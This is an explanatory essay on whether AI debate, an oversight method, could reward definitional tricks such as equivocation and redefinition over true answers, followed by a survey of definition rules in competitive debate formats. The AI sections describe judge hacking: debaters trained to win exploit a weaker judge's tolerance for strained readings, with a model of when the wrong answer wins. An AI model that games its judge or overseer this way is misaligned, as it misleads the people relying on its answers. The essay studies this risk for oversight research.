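# Can debate-based AI oversight reward definitional maneuvering over truth?

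## How AI debate works and what a definitional move is

AI debate is a training or oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing positions and a judge's verdict decides their reward. The judge may be a person or an AI model, and is usually less capable than the debaters. Researchers study the method because they expect AI systems to give answers that nobody can check unaided, such as whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct. They hope an opponent of equal ability will expose errors the judge would miss.

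In competitive debate, a side can win a round by arguing over what a word means or who has to prove what, without establishing anything new about the facts. If AI systems trained to win debates learn the same habits, debate may reward skill with definitions over true answers.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at the AI company OpenAI. Their game has five steps:

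1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" uses the running example of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and neither side expects to overturn. Nobody has to list every argument for and against each place, because two strong opponents will steer the debate to the point that decides the answer.

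The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own) both agents therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question and support it with theorems about idealised judges and a small experiment.

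The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if both had to name their digit in advance, and 74.4% if they did not, since the liar could then change its answer during the game. Naming a digit commits the liar to one claim because a digit has only one meaning. An English sentence may have several meanings, in which case a debater can keep the same words and still change its claim.

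In the 2018 game, a debater can win by showing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whatever else the opponent said. In competitive debate, by contrast, speakers are penalized for leaving an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need their rule to keep debates short, but it could also let a quibble over a single word decide the whole debate.

### What training rewards

Training works by self-play. A model debates a copy of itself many times, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to wins. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between people at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a single debate gives little reason to trust the winner. The hope is that a model trained for long enough to win will come to give correct answers. Barnes added that a second model can learn to imitate the human judges and supply most of the verdicts. That model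 would presumably learn the judges' tolerance for odd definitions as well as their good judgment.

Nothing in this process measures truth directly. Irving and colleagues considered giving both agents an extra reward for honesty but rejected the idea, because they had no prior definition of honesty and the agents could collude on consistent lies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer offers a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model acting as judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results, reasoning that anyone with such answers could train on them directly without a judge.

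A debater can therefore raise its reward by being right or by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Researchers call the latter judge hacking. Reliably accepting strained definitions would be one such error. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, so a habit of using convenient definitions would reach users with no opponent to object.

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI (or a person standing in for one) argues for one answer to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, with the consultant having to defend the wrong answer half the time. When people were the experts, judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time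 after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 was the expert, there was no difference. Forcing the consultant to argue for falsehoods may exaggerate debate's advantage, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used an "open" consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer. In either version, if the consultant shifts the meaning of a word, the judge has to notice without help.

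### Clarification, equivocation, redefinition and procedure

An invented example helps separate four things that look alike in a transcript. A town library made 50,000 loans last year, covering 9,000 different titles, and 46,000 loans this year, covering 9,800. The question is whether the library lent more books this year than last. Most people would take "more books" to mean more loans, and on that reading the answer is no.

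In **honest clarification**, a debater points out what is unclear and explains how the answer depends on it. For example, a debater might say that the question leaves open whether e-books count, but that loans fell either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from other ways a question can be unclear. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, while a vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases. "My aunt" is neither, because it has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which parent's sister she is. All three can call for clarification, but only ambiguity gives a debater two established meanings to switch between.

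**Equivocation** uses one term in two senses within an argument, so that no single sense makes every step true. For example, a debater might argue that the library lent more books this year, and that a library that lends more books has a busier checkout desk, so the desk was busier. The first premise is true if "more books" means more titles, and the second is true if it means more loans. The conclusion is false, even though each premise would pass a quick check.

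**Redefinition** replaces the question with a different one. The debater says that "more books" properly means more different books, and answers yes. The reasoning is valid and the figures are accurate, but they don't answer the original question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, guarded against a similar problem in an experiment that assigned each debater a true or a false statement. They worried that models tuned to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required every argument to fit a broader stance on the topic. The rule was a precaution, and it doesn't show how often models would do this without it.

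Equivocation and redefinition are both definitional moves. A debater who makes one tries to win by changing or exploiting the meaning of a term or question, while the underlying facts stay the same. A **procedural argument**, by contrast, is a claim that a side should lose because of the rules, the burden of proof or its conduct, whatever the merits of its case. An example is "My opponent had to prove the increase and gave no figures for December", which would work equally well with loans or titles.

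This separation is old. *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (Nadeau, 1959) reconstructs the scheme of Hermagoras, a rhetorician of the second century BC, who sorted disputes by whether they concerned fact, definition, quality (how serious the matter is) or objection. Objection covered whether there should be any formal action and whether this particular body should take it. Later writers sometimes combined these categories. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Latin handbook of about 86 BC, put definition and objection under one "legal" heading, which is understandable because both let an advocate win without contesting what happened.

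### A test for definitional moves

A reading is one precise interpretation of an ambiguous question or claim. A judge can test whether a debater's success depended on the reading by keeping the facts fixed, changing the reading, and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the library case, the judge gets all four figures and decides the question once with "loans" in place of "books" and once with "titles". If the debater who answered yes loses on loans and wins on titles, its success depended on the reading.

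The idea resembles a test that the philosopher David Chalmers uses in *Verbal Disputes* to find out whether two people really disagree. They stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement that matters to the original one. In an example Chalmers takes from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him, and people dispute whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the words "go round", both sides accept the same account of who moved where, so no disagreement remains. But if people dispute whether someone is a murderer, they can still disagree, without using the word "murderer", about what the accused did with a knife. When the dispute has the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces X with two numbered terms, one for each proposed definition, and looks for disagreement about those.

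This method needs one change for AI debate. Chalmers can ask the parties what they still disagree about, but AI debaters' reward depends on the disagreement, so they may prolong it for that reason alone. It is safer to watch the judge's verdict and take the facts from an independent record. Researchers can do this in experiments where they know the answer, but it is much harder in the cases people want debate for, where the facts are in doubt.

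The test also helps to tell the four kinds of argument apart. Redefinition wins on one reading and loses on another. Equivocation wins only when the word's meaning isn't fixed, and loses on every fixed reading if the judge makes no other mistake. A procedural argument gets the same verdict on every reading. Clarification can depend on the reading as much as redefinition does, but the debater says so. Chalmers acknowledges a gap in the method, which is that for some very basic terms, perhaps "good", there may be no other words in which to state the readings.

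### When a strained reading wins

Return to the debater who answers yes by counting titles. It is wrong on the ordinary reading and right on a strained one. Let p be the chance that the judge adopts the strained reading once both sides have spoken. Let a be the debater's chance of winning if the judge adopts it, and b its chance if the judge keeps to the ordinary reading. Then

W = p·a + (1 − p)·b

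is its overall chance of winning. Judges make mistakes about facts too, so a will fall short of 1 and b will not be quite 0. Take a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. If the judge adopts the strained reading three times in ten, W is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. If the judge does so half the time, W is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and the wrong answer wins most debates.

As long as a is above one half and b below it, W exceeds one half when

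p > (½ − b) / (a − b).

| a | b | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The second row describes a judge who is poor at catching plain errors, so one success in five for the strained reading is enough for the wrong answer to break even. The third row describes a judge who gets the facts right 90% of the time on either reading. Whenever accuracy is equal on both readings, the break-even point is one half, however accurate the judge is. Better fact-checking can even help the wrong answer. If p is 0.6, raising accuracy on both readings from 70% to 90% raises the wrong answer's chance of winning from 0.54 to 0.58, because the judge applies the wrong reading more reliably.

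Whether one half is the right threshold depends on the format. In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers. Two copies of one model that both give the true answer should each win about half the time, so a debater gains by switching to a false answer only if W is above one half. Many experiments assign the sides instead. A debater assigned the wrong answer would win with probability b by arguing plainly, and any p above zero improves its chances. But a judge who recognises the manoeuvre may trust the debater less. If that lowers b from 0.2 to 0.1, the manoeuvre still helps once p passes one in eight.

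The opponent's job is to keep p low, and a strained reading has to be answered differently from an ordinary lie. Loan records can refute a lie about the number of loans, but they can't settle a dispute over what "more books" means, because both sides already accept the records. The honest debater has to persuade the judge about what the questioner wanted to know, and there may be no simple fact that settles that.

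### When a dispute over words is legitimate

Sometimes a dispute has to settle what a word means. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade an automatic gun for cocaine, and federal law raised the penalty for using a firearm in a drug crime. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that trading a gun counts as using it. The test gives a clear result here, since the outcome changes with the reading while the facts stay the same. But neither side was cheating, because the Court had to decide what the law covered, and a prison term depended on it. Chalmers makes the same point about contracts and promises, where settling what a word means may be the only way to learn whether someone has kept their side.

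Everyday questions can be open in the same way. "Where should I go on vacation?" leaves open whether warmth matters more than cost, and the traveller may not have decided. If two readings fit the question equally well, neither answer is simply the true one, so a win for either side doesn't mean the debate rewarded a false answer. The library case is different because one reading is plainly the ordinary one.

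A ban on arguing about definitions would therefore rule out honest answers along with evasive ones. Irving and colleagues allow a debater to say that a question cannot be answered with confidence, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, if it can defend this claim against an opponent. They also warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing can be known for certain. The same would be true if "it depends what you mean" always won.

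## Definition rules in parliamentary and World Schools debate

Debating organisations allow arguments about definitions, but they give one side the job of defining the question, restrict how it may do so, and let the other side object early.

British Parliamentary and World Schools debate both use rules of this kind. In British Parliamentary, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships, two teams of two argue for a motion (the statement under debate) and two argue against it. In World Schools, a format for secondary-school students, one team of three (the proposition) argues for the motion and another (the opposition) argues against it. Organisers choose the motion and assign the sides, so debaters often defend views they don't hold. Judges decide who argued better, and nobody checks whether the motion is true. A tournament round can therefore show that a definition decided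 the result, but it usually can't show that a false answer beat a true one.

### Who defines the motion

In both formats, the first speaker for the motion, called the Prime Minister in British Parliamentary debate, defines it. Under the 2015 edition of the World Universities Debating Championships' (WUDC) *Debating and Judging Manual*, everyone then debates the motion as the Prime Minister defined it, even if the other teams and the judges had read it differently. Some details may have changed since then, because organisers overhauled the text in 2021 and the newest edition, the *WUDC Manual*, is from the 2026 championship in Sofia.

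The World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) requires the proposition to give "a reasonable definition of the motion". Its clauses on definitions are the same as those in the Championships' *Rules* (2007).

Someone has to define the motion, or the two sides may argue about different things, but the speaker who defines it also wants to win. Stockley, in *Defining Motions & Constructing Cases* (2002), describes a national final on whether "we need a world government". The proposition took this to mean a new court for crimes such as genocide, much like the International Criminal Court that governments were then setting up. Stockley presumes that the team wanted to make its opponents' preparation useless and leave them the harder side. The team kept asking whether the opposition wanted people to commit genocide without punishment. Hardly anyone would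 say yes, but the question has little to do with world government.

### Definitions outside the rules

The clearest abuses are definitions that make the motion obviously true (a truism) or true by definition (a tautology), leaving the opposition nothing to argue. In a 1995 World Schools semi-final on the motion "extremism is the catalyst for progress", one proposition team worried that it would have to defend groups such as the IRA, so it defined extremism as radical groups that contribute to the advancement of society. Its case then amounted to the claim that groups that advance society help society advance, and no fact about any group could count against that. According to Stockley, the first opposition speaker pointed out the tautology and her team won unanimously.

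Squirreling means defining the motion outside its evident meaning, often so that a team can use a case it prepared in advance. World Schools rules also ban place-setting and time-setting, which confine a general motion to a particular place or time. The truism example in this table is Stockley's, and the others come from the World Schools Debating Championships' *Speakers' Briefing*, which organisers adapted from material for the 2024 championship.

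| Form | Motion | Definition outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Truism | The sun is rising in the East | The sun literally rises in the east |
| Squirreling | Ban gambling | Ban risky behaviour such as taking hard drugs, since users gamble with their lives |
| Place-setting | Ban commercial surrogacy | Ban it only in low-income nations |
| Time-setting | Citizens should use civil disobedience against unjust laws | They should have done so in apartheid South Africa |

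Some motions imply a time or place. If the motion is that NATO should not have withdrawn combat troops from Afghanistan, the proposition may set the debate in 2011–2014, when NATO was considering withdrawal.

The two formats set different limits on definitions. In the 2015 British Parliamentary manual, a definition is invalid only if it contradicts the motion's words or leaves out many of the cases they cover. For example, a definition that charges tolls only on motorways contradicts a motion about "all roads". Breaking the "spirit of the motion" does not make a definition invalid. The World Schools briefing uses nearly the same phrase to explain squirreling, so its debaters can object to more definitions and its judges have more to interpret.

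A narrow argument is different from a narrow definition. In a 2002 World Schools semi-final on the motion that "this House would compromise civil liberties in the interest of security", a proposition team defined the motion as introducing national identity cards. In that year's grand final, on whether the media had become too powerful, the proposition argued only that the media intruded on private lives. Stockley considers the identity-card definition illegitimate and the media case legitimate, and checks each by putting "because" between the motion and the case. "The media has become too powerful because it intrudes on private lives" makes sense, but "Civil liberties should be compromised because identity cards are beneficial" does not, since one good example can't establish a general principle. The media team kept the question broad and took the risk of relying on a single argument to answer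 it.

### The ordinary intelligent person

World Schools debaters and judges decide whether a definition is reasonable by asking, "What would an ordinary intelligent person reading the motion think that it is about?" If the motion has an obvious meaning, the proposition must use it. If it doesn't, the proposition may choose any meaning that such a person would accept and that leaves room for a real debate. For example, "United States military bases in Asia" might or might not include bases in the Middle East. Stockley thinks either reading is fair, so the opposition has to prepare for both.

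A dictionary sense of a word can still be the wrong definition for a motion. On the motion "rape is a problem for us all", one team defined "rape" as the oilseed crop. The word does have that sense, but no ordinary reader would have thought the motion was about farming.

The standard also stops the opposition from winning with a single counterexample. One competent politician makes "all politicians are incompetent" literally false, but World Schools judges ask the proposition to prove an absolute claim in a "significant majority of cases". The opposition must show that it fails in at least a significant minority.

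*Bases debateUP*, a Spanish-language rulebook for British Parliamentary debate, requires judges to imagine an average informed voter, which limits what they may take for granted and is meant to keep them from relying on their own tastes. But they may not credit a clearly irrational argument just because such a voter would have believed it.

A team can still win through framing, which means choosing which aspects of a question the judge considers or which criteria the judge applies. The motion in the 1995 World Schools grand final was that the United Nations had failed. The opposition expected to debate whether the UN met its objectives and had prepared examples of peacekeeping and development work. The proposition argued that an institution fails if it performs worse than it should, and that the UN had done so by not adapting over fifty years. It also answered the opposition's examples, arguing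 for instance that politics and bureaucracy had hampered peacekeeping. The proposition won, which Stockley attributes to its more careful criteria for failure. Those criteria fit the word "failed" well enough to be legitimate, even though they changed which facts mattered.

### How a definitional challenge works

A definitional challenge is a formal objection to the other side's interpretation of the motion. In World Schools debate it runs as follows:

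1. The opposition decides whether to object. It may accept an unreasonable definition, or broaden the debate back to the motion's wording by answering the narrow case and adding examples of its own.
2. If it wants to challenge, its first speaker must do so. Silence counts as acceptance, and later speakers may object only if the proposition significantly alters its definition.
3. The speaker explains why the definition is unreasonable.
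4. The speaker offers a replacement, which must itself be reasonable, and argues a case based on it.
5. The second proposition speaker defends the original definition. If that speaker doesn't contest the replacement, the proposition has accepted it.
6. The judge compares the arguments for the two definitions, then weighs the cases.

British Parliamentary debate has a similar deadline. A team must challenge the definition in the first opposition speech or in a point of information (a short interjection) during the Prime Minister's speech. Later teams may reopen the definition only in extreme cases, such as a tautology. Judges then assess each team on the debate as it stood when that team spoke, so an opening team doesn't lose credit because the question changed afterwards.

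Judges are supposed to decide a challenge on the arguments they hear. Stockley writes that even a judge who thinks a definition is a tautology needs the opposition to explain why, although a bizarre definition needs less explanation. British Parliamentary judges likewise don't question a definition unless a team objects to it. An unreasonable definition can therefore stand if no team challenges it well.

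A team that wins the definitional challenge does not automatically win the debate. World Schools judges mark definitional arguments under strategy, which is worth 20 of the 100 marks for a main speech. They must award between 12 and 16 marks for it, so strategy alone can separate two speakers by at most four marks. The greater harm to a team that loses the definition is that arguments built on it may become irrelevant.

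The World Schools rules permit a challenge only when a definition breaks rule 5.2 or 5.3, which concern how general the definition and the proof must be. Read literally, this would protect many truisms and squirrels from challenge. The rule numbers are probably left over from an older edition, since the bans on truisms and squirrels are in 6.2 and 6.3 and another clause allows a challenge to any unreasonable definition.

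### Arguing "even if"

An opposition that challenges a definition may lose the debate if the judge disagrees, because it has spent its time on a different question. An "even if" case protects against this. The team argues that the definition is unreasonable, presents its own case under a better one, and then argues that the proposition's case fails even if the original definition stands.

The World Universities manual recommends that a team challenging a definition also argue on the proposition's terms. Stockley thinks this is almost always worse than the other options, because the team then has three issues to cover and its willingness to argue on those terms makes the challenge look less urgent.

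An invented example shows when each piece of advice makes sense. Suppose a definition is slanted but still debatable, and the opposition's chances of winning the round are these:

| Opposition's response | If the judge would uphold a challenge | If the judge would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the definition | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Challenge only | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Challenge with "even if" | 0.65 | 0.20 |

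If the judge would uphold a challenge with probability q, a team that only challenges wins with probability 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q), and a team that adds "even if" wins with probability 0.65q + 0.20(1 − q). On these figures, accepting the definition is best when q is below about 0.22, "even if" is best between 0.22 and 0.5, and challenging alone is best above 0.5. "Even if" is most useful, then, when the judge is hard to predict. If Stockley is right that adding "even if" weakens the challenge, the range where it is best shrinks.

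With a truism, the opposition has no chance under the original definition. It has to challenge, and an "even if" argument would add nothing.

### One motion, fairly and unfairly defined

The World Universities Debating Championships manual uses the motion "This House would allow prisoners to vote" as an example. A fair definition is that prisoners may take part in elections. If the opposition objects that this would give the vote to children in prison, the judge should give the objection no credit, because nobody would reasonably assume that. If it objects that the definition doesn't exclude murderers, the challenge also fails, but the opposition may still argue that letting murderers vote is a bad idea. The government can't answer that argument by claiming that it obviously never meant murderers.

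Now suppose the Prime Minister limits the vote to prisoners with less than a week left to serve. This leaves out most prisoners, but people can still disagree about the policy. The first opposition speaker points out that the definition is unfairly narrow and opposes the policy anyway. The judge should penalise the Prime Minister, and the debate continues on the narrow definition.

A more extreme squirrel would define the motion as giving the vote to wrongfully accused prisoners after their release. These people are no longer prisoners, and few would deny them a vote. The opposition objects that the motion concerns people in prison, restores that meaning, and argues against letting them vote. The judge should accept the replacement definition, and the remaining teams should debate it.

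The test from the previous section explains the difference. When "prisoners" regains its ordinary meaning, a nearly unanswerable case for voting becomes contested, even though the facts about prisons and elections haven't changed. The judge should give little weight to arguments about released people, but the opposition must still show that serving prisoners should not vote. If the opposition's case is weak and the government answers it well, the government can win despite its bad definition.

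### How the American norms changed

In its event description, *World Schools Debate* (2017), the National Speech & Debate Association, a US organisation for school debating, encourages debaters to focus on issues instead of procedural arguments, in contrast to American policy debate, where topicality is a standard argument.

In the 2023 edition of the National Speech & Debate Association's *Norms in World Schools Debate*, squirreling "is not allowed and is considered strategically bad". The 2024 edition, which appears to be the latest, drops both the word and the explicit ban. It describes definitions that purposefully limit the debate "to an unreasonable or unpredictable degree" only as "strategically bad".

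The change probably matters less than it seems. Both editions ban time-setting and place-setting and require definitions to be reasonable, obvious and fair. In both years, judges had to "holistically compare both definitions" and neither side lost automatically, so a team that squirreled faced a judge's disapproval rather than disqualification.

### Do the rules work?

The rules discourage teams from trying to win by definition. A team that squirrels, or defines the motion unreasonably, risks having its whole case judged irrelevant, and a team that objects to a fair definition wastes time and may lose marks. But the rules leave the meaning of "reasonable" to the judge, so two judges who differ on how an ordinary reader would understand the motion may reach different verdicts on the same arguments.

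None of these rulebooks and guides gives figures for how often teams challenge definitions or how often those challenges succeed, though the 2015 British Parliamentary manual calls challenges "incredibly rare". Stockley's cases are teaching examples, so they can't be used to estimate either rate.

Even a reliable count of challenges would miss many bad definitions. In the final on world government, the opposition knew that the motion did not mean a criminal court, but it accepted the definition to avoid a dispute over words in front of several hundred guests. It argued instead that the proposed court would add little to the one already planned. Stockley suggests that accepting may also make sense when a definition is borderline and the judges might side with the proposition. A team seeking an unfair advantage may therefore do better with a slightly slanted definition than an outrageous one.

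## Topicality and other procedural arguments in American policy debate

In American policy debate, a team can often win the round by winning the argument over a definition, whereas in World Schools debate it must still win the rest of the debate.

Two teams of two debate a resolution that stays the same all season. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan under the resolution, and the negative team tries to persuade the judge to reject it. The negative can attack the plan's merits, for example by arguing that it would cost too much or wouldn't work. It can also argue topicality, which is the claim that the plan falls outside the resolution's wording. If the judge agrees, the affirmative normally loses, however good the plan is.

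### The parts of a topicality argument

A topicality argument joins a claim about what a word means to a procedural claim about who should lose. In a coaching guide hosted by the University of Vermont, David Cheshier advises the negative to give the judge a clear test, such as whether a plan cuts weapons of mass destruction by 50%. Suppose the resolution calls for a "significant" limit on such weapons, and the plan would cut the country's nuclear warheads by 30%. The negative's argument would have four parts:

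1. Interpretation: a significant limit is a cut of at least 50%.
2. Violation: the plan cuts only 30%.
3. Standards, which Wikipedia's *Topicality (policy debate)* defines as the reasons why the interpretation is superior. A 50% line is easy to apply, and it keeps the number of possible plans small enough to research.
4. Voting issue, the reason the violation should decide the round. The affirmative's job was to support the resolution, and a plan outside it makes the negative's preparation useless.

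The affirmative can reply that its plan meets the interpretation, or it can offer its own. DebateUS's guide *Debating Topicality* recommends preparing a definition of every term in the resolution and an explanation of how the plan meets it. Here the affirmative might say that a cut of a quarter is significant, that a 50% rule would exclude most realistic treaties, and that the negative can still use all its usual arguments about deterrence.

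### Competing interpretations and reasonability

Judges have two main ways of settling a dispute over definitions. Under competing interpretations, the judge adopts the better of the two definitions. Under reasonability, the affirmative's definition only has to be fair, even if the negative's is better.

Suppose a judge hears the speeches about the weapons plan and scores each definition out of 10 for how well a season of debates under it would go. The negative's definition gets 7 and the affirmative's gets 6. The judge considers any score of at least 5 fair. Under competing interpretations, the affirmative loses the round because its definition scored lower. Under reasonability, its definition passes, and the affirmative wins if it is ahead on the plan's merits. The speeches, the facts about the weapons and the judge's opinion of each definition are the same in both cases.

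| Negative's definition | Affirmative's definition | Winner on topicality under competing interpretations | Winner on topicality under reasonability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | Negative | Affirmative |
| 7 | 4 | Negative | Negative |
| 7 | 8 | Affirmative | Affirmative |

The two approaches disagree only when the affirmative's definition is fair but weaker than the negative's.

Under either approach, a definition can win because it would make for better debates, even if it stretches the word's ordinary meaning. Debaters appeal to ordinary usage, but also to how much each side would have to research and what students would learn.

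DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 1* (2021), written for the one-on-one Lincoln-Douglas format, objects that under competing interpretations any marginal advantage is enough to win. DebateUS also defends reasonability, arguing that because words have many meanings, a negative team can always find a definition that the plan fails to meet.

The problem with reasonability is that the result depends on how fair the judge thinks a definition must be. If the judge in the example required a score of 6.5, the affirmative would lose either way, and it might not learn this until after the round. In *Paradigm*, a statement of how he judges, the high-school coach Bosley finds competing interpretations more intuitive, though often because debaters don't explain reasonability properly.

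### The 2001 final

The 2001 final of the National Debate Tournament, a US college championship, was decided on the meaning of "development assistance". Iowa, the affirmative, had a plan for health aid. Emory argued that development assistance means aid whose primary purpose is economic development. Iowa answered that it covers anything in the development assistance budget of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and won 3–2.

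Mike Hester, one of the three judges who voted for Iowa, explained his decision in Wake Forest University's *NDT 2000 Final Round Ballots* (the university's *Judges Ballots* index dates the round to 2001). Hester accepted Iowa's claim that USAID justifies every item in the budget as promoting economic development, so the two definitions covered much the same programmes. Emory's argument was then only a demand that the affirmative claim an economic benefit. Hester thought this arbitrary, because it was unclear whose purpose would count or what would happen if a plan had several. A budget list at least gives a definite answer. Hester was more certain that Emory's definition would be bad for debate than that Iowa's would be.

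None of this settles whether the health aid would have helped anyone. Hester thought Emory should have relied instead on its counterplan (an alternative policy) and on arguments against Iowa's case that Iowa had left unanswered. Topicality still won two of the five votes. Scott Harris, who cast one of them, wrote twelve years later in the National Debate Tournament's *2013 Final Round Ballots* that he still counts that Emory team among the tournament's winners.

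According to Hester, Emory won over those two judges partly through timing. In its opening argument, Emory predicted Iowa's definition and attacked it. Emory then claimed that Iowa's early reply had not addressed those attacks and that Iowa's later answers were new arguments that came too late to count.

### Unanswered arguments and speed

Timing matters this much because policy debaters usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded. Judges keep notes, called the flow, that set each argument beside its reply. Zach Casey, a judge listed in the *Judge Philosophy Booklet* (2023) of UIL, the league that runs school competitions in Texas, considers an argument without a response won by the team that made it. Under that rule, a false claim counts as true for the rest of the round if the other team doesn't answer it.

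The rule rewards speed, and many debaters speak very fast, a practice known as spreading, to fit in more arguments than the other side can answer. Suppose a negative team makes six procedural arguments in two minutes, and each takes 40 seconds to answer. The affirmative then needs four minutes of its next nine-minute speech to answer them all. If it skips one to defend its plan, the negative can devote its remaining speeches to that argument, even if one sentence would have refuted it.

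Some judges refuse to reward this. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements by college judges, Danny Province writes that if a debater makes six procedural arguments only to exploit the ones an opponent misses, he will ignore the missed arguments and consider only what both sides discussed. Chad Meadows, in the same collection, encourages fast speech when it brings more research into the round but won't reward a barrage of bad arguments. But judges can also encourage the technical style. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) examined the 2014 final of the Cross Examination Debate Association's college championship and found that feedback reinforced speed, jargon and technical argument.

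The 2018 AI debate game removes some of this pressure, because debaters there may leave arguments unanswered.

### Theory arguments

Theory arguments are procedural arguments about how an opponent has debated. One common complaint is that the negative proposed several counterplans and then abandoned the ones that went badly. Another concerns disclosure, the practice of telling opponents before the round which case they will face.

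DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 2* (2021) uses the example of a debater who discloses 29 minutes before a round instead of 30. Under competing interpretations, that debater could lose if a 30-minute rule is even slightly better than the alternative, while under reasonability the one-minute delay is probably harmless. DebateDrills answers the worry that reasonability invites abuse by saying it excuses only small amounts of abuse.

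Judges also disagree about the penalty. One judge, in another set of *Judge Philosophies*, would by default reject the offending argument and let the team continue. Bosley likewise says he is hard to persuade that most objections to counterplans are reasons to reject a team. Rejecting only the argument makes less sense for topicality, because an affirmative that loses its plan has little left to defend.

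A team usually risks little by raising topicality. Meadows and another college judge, Brent Brossmann, both say that it isn't a "reverse voting issue", meaning that the negative doesn't lose the round just because its topicality argument fails. Suppose a negative team has a 45% chance of winning on the merits and adds a topicality argument with a 15% chance of success. If the two chances are independent, it wins with probability

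1 − (0.85 × 0.55) ≈ 0.53.

Time spent on topicality may weaken the rest of the negative's case, but on these figures the argument still helps as long as the negative's chance of winning on the merits stays above about 35%. A team can therefore have good reason to make a topicality argument that it expects to lose.

### How far judges differ

Judges in the Texas booklet rated how often they vote on topicality, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (often). Of the first 21 judges in alphabetical order, six answered 5, eight answered 4, five answered 3, one answered 2 and one answered 1. The judge who answered 1 expected someone else to take over before the tournament. These ratings are self-reported, and the booklet has no record of how the judges actually voted.

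Judges who will vote on topicality may disagree about how much it counts. Manuel Acevedo judges by "stock issues", a traditional list of requirements that includes topicality, and holds that the negative wins by showing that the affirmative fails any one of them. Matthew Ballway votes for the team that better upholds most of them. An off-topic plan that was otherwise sound would lose before Acevedo but might win before Ballway. UIL's *Criteria for Judging CX Debate* is closer to Ballway's approach, since it lists topicality as one of six issues that judges should balance.

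Brossmann and Meadows disagree about what the negative must prove. Brossmann requires proof of "in-round abuse", meaning that the plan took away important arguments the negative should have had. Meadows calls proof of abuse irrelevant and asks for well-explained standards. In the weapons example, the negative kept all its arguments about deterrence, so it would struggle to win topicality before Brossmann but could well win before Meadows.

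An argument that persuades one judge can lose the round before another. Amanda Stauder, in a separate set of *Judge Philosophies*, says she normally decides topicality before anything else and finds claims about its effect on education especially compelling. A judge in another *Judge Philosophies* collection says teams sidestep the issue when they argue that an off-topic plan makes debate less educational, and promises to vote against any team that does so. These collections cover parliamentary and one-on-one debate as well as policy debate, so the format may explain some of the variation.

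Judges publish these statements so that debaters can adapt to them. The Texas league tells debaters to bring the booklet every day, and teams at the National Debate Tournament rank the available judges in advance. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Guide* (2025) treats specific biases about a topic or an argument's content as a problem, and the association may modify or remove statements that don't meet its standards. But a team that knows its judge often votes on topicality has a reason to argue topicality, whatever it thinks of the plan.

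### Framework and the 2013 final

Framework arguments concern the purpose of the round. One team may say the judge should choose the better government policy, while the other says the judge should oppose an injustice within debate. Debaters call each proposal a "role of the ballot", where the ballot is the judge's vote and written explanation.

The 2013 National Debate Tournament final was a dispute of this kind. The resolution called on the US government to reduce restrictions on energy production or increase financial incentives for it. Elijah Smith and Ryan Wash of Emporia State University, on the affirmative, beat Peyton Lee and Arjun Vellayappan of Northwestern University 3–2. Emporia was the first team to win both national college titles in the same year, according to results published by the National Debate Tournament (2013).

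Emporia didn't propose an energy plan. Smith and Wash, whom one judge described as the first openly gay black male partnership to reach the final, argued that debate should be a "home" for people who feel excluded from it. They borrowed a line from the musical *The Wiz*, "ease on down the road together". Under their approach, teams could debate energy policy or use their rounds to challenge the practices of debate.

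Northwestern argued that every affirmative should defend government action under the resolution. It said that a shared topic lets both sides prepare, and that practice in policy debate helps people deal with problems such as global warming. It added that debaters could still tell personal stories in support of an energy plan.

The tournament's published ballots include three of the five judges:

| Judge | Vote | Central question | Main reason for the vote |
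|---|---|---|---|
| Foley | Emporia | Can the two models of debate coexist, and whom does each leave out? | Emporia's model left room for enough policy debate, while Northwestern's did too little for people who already felt excluded |
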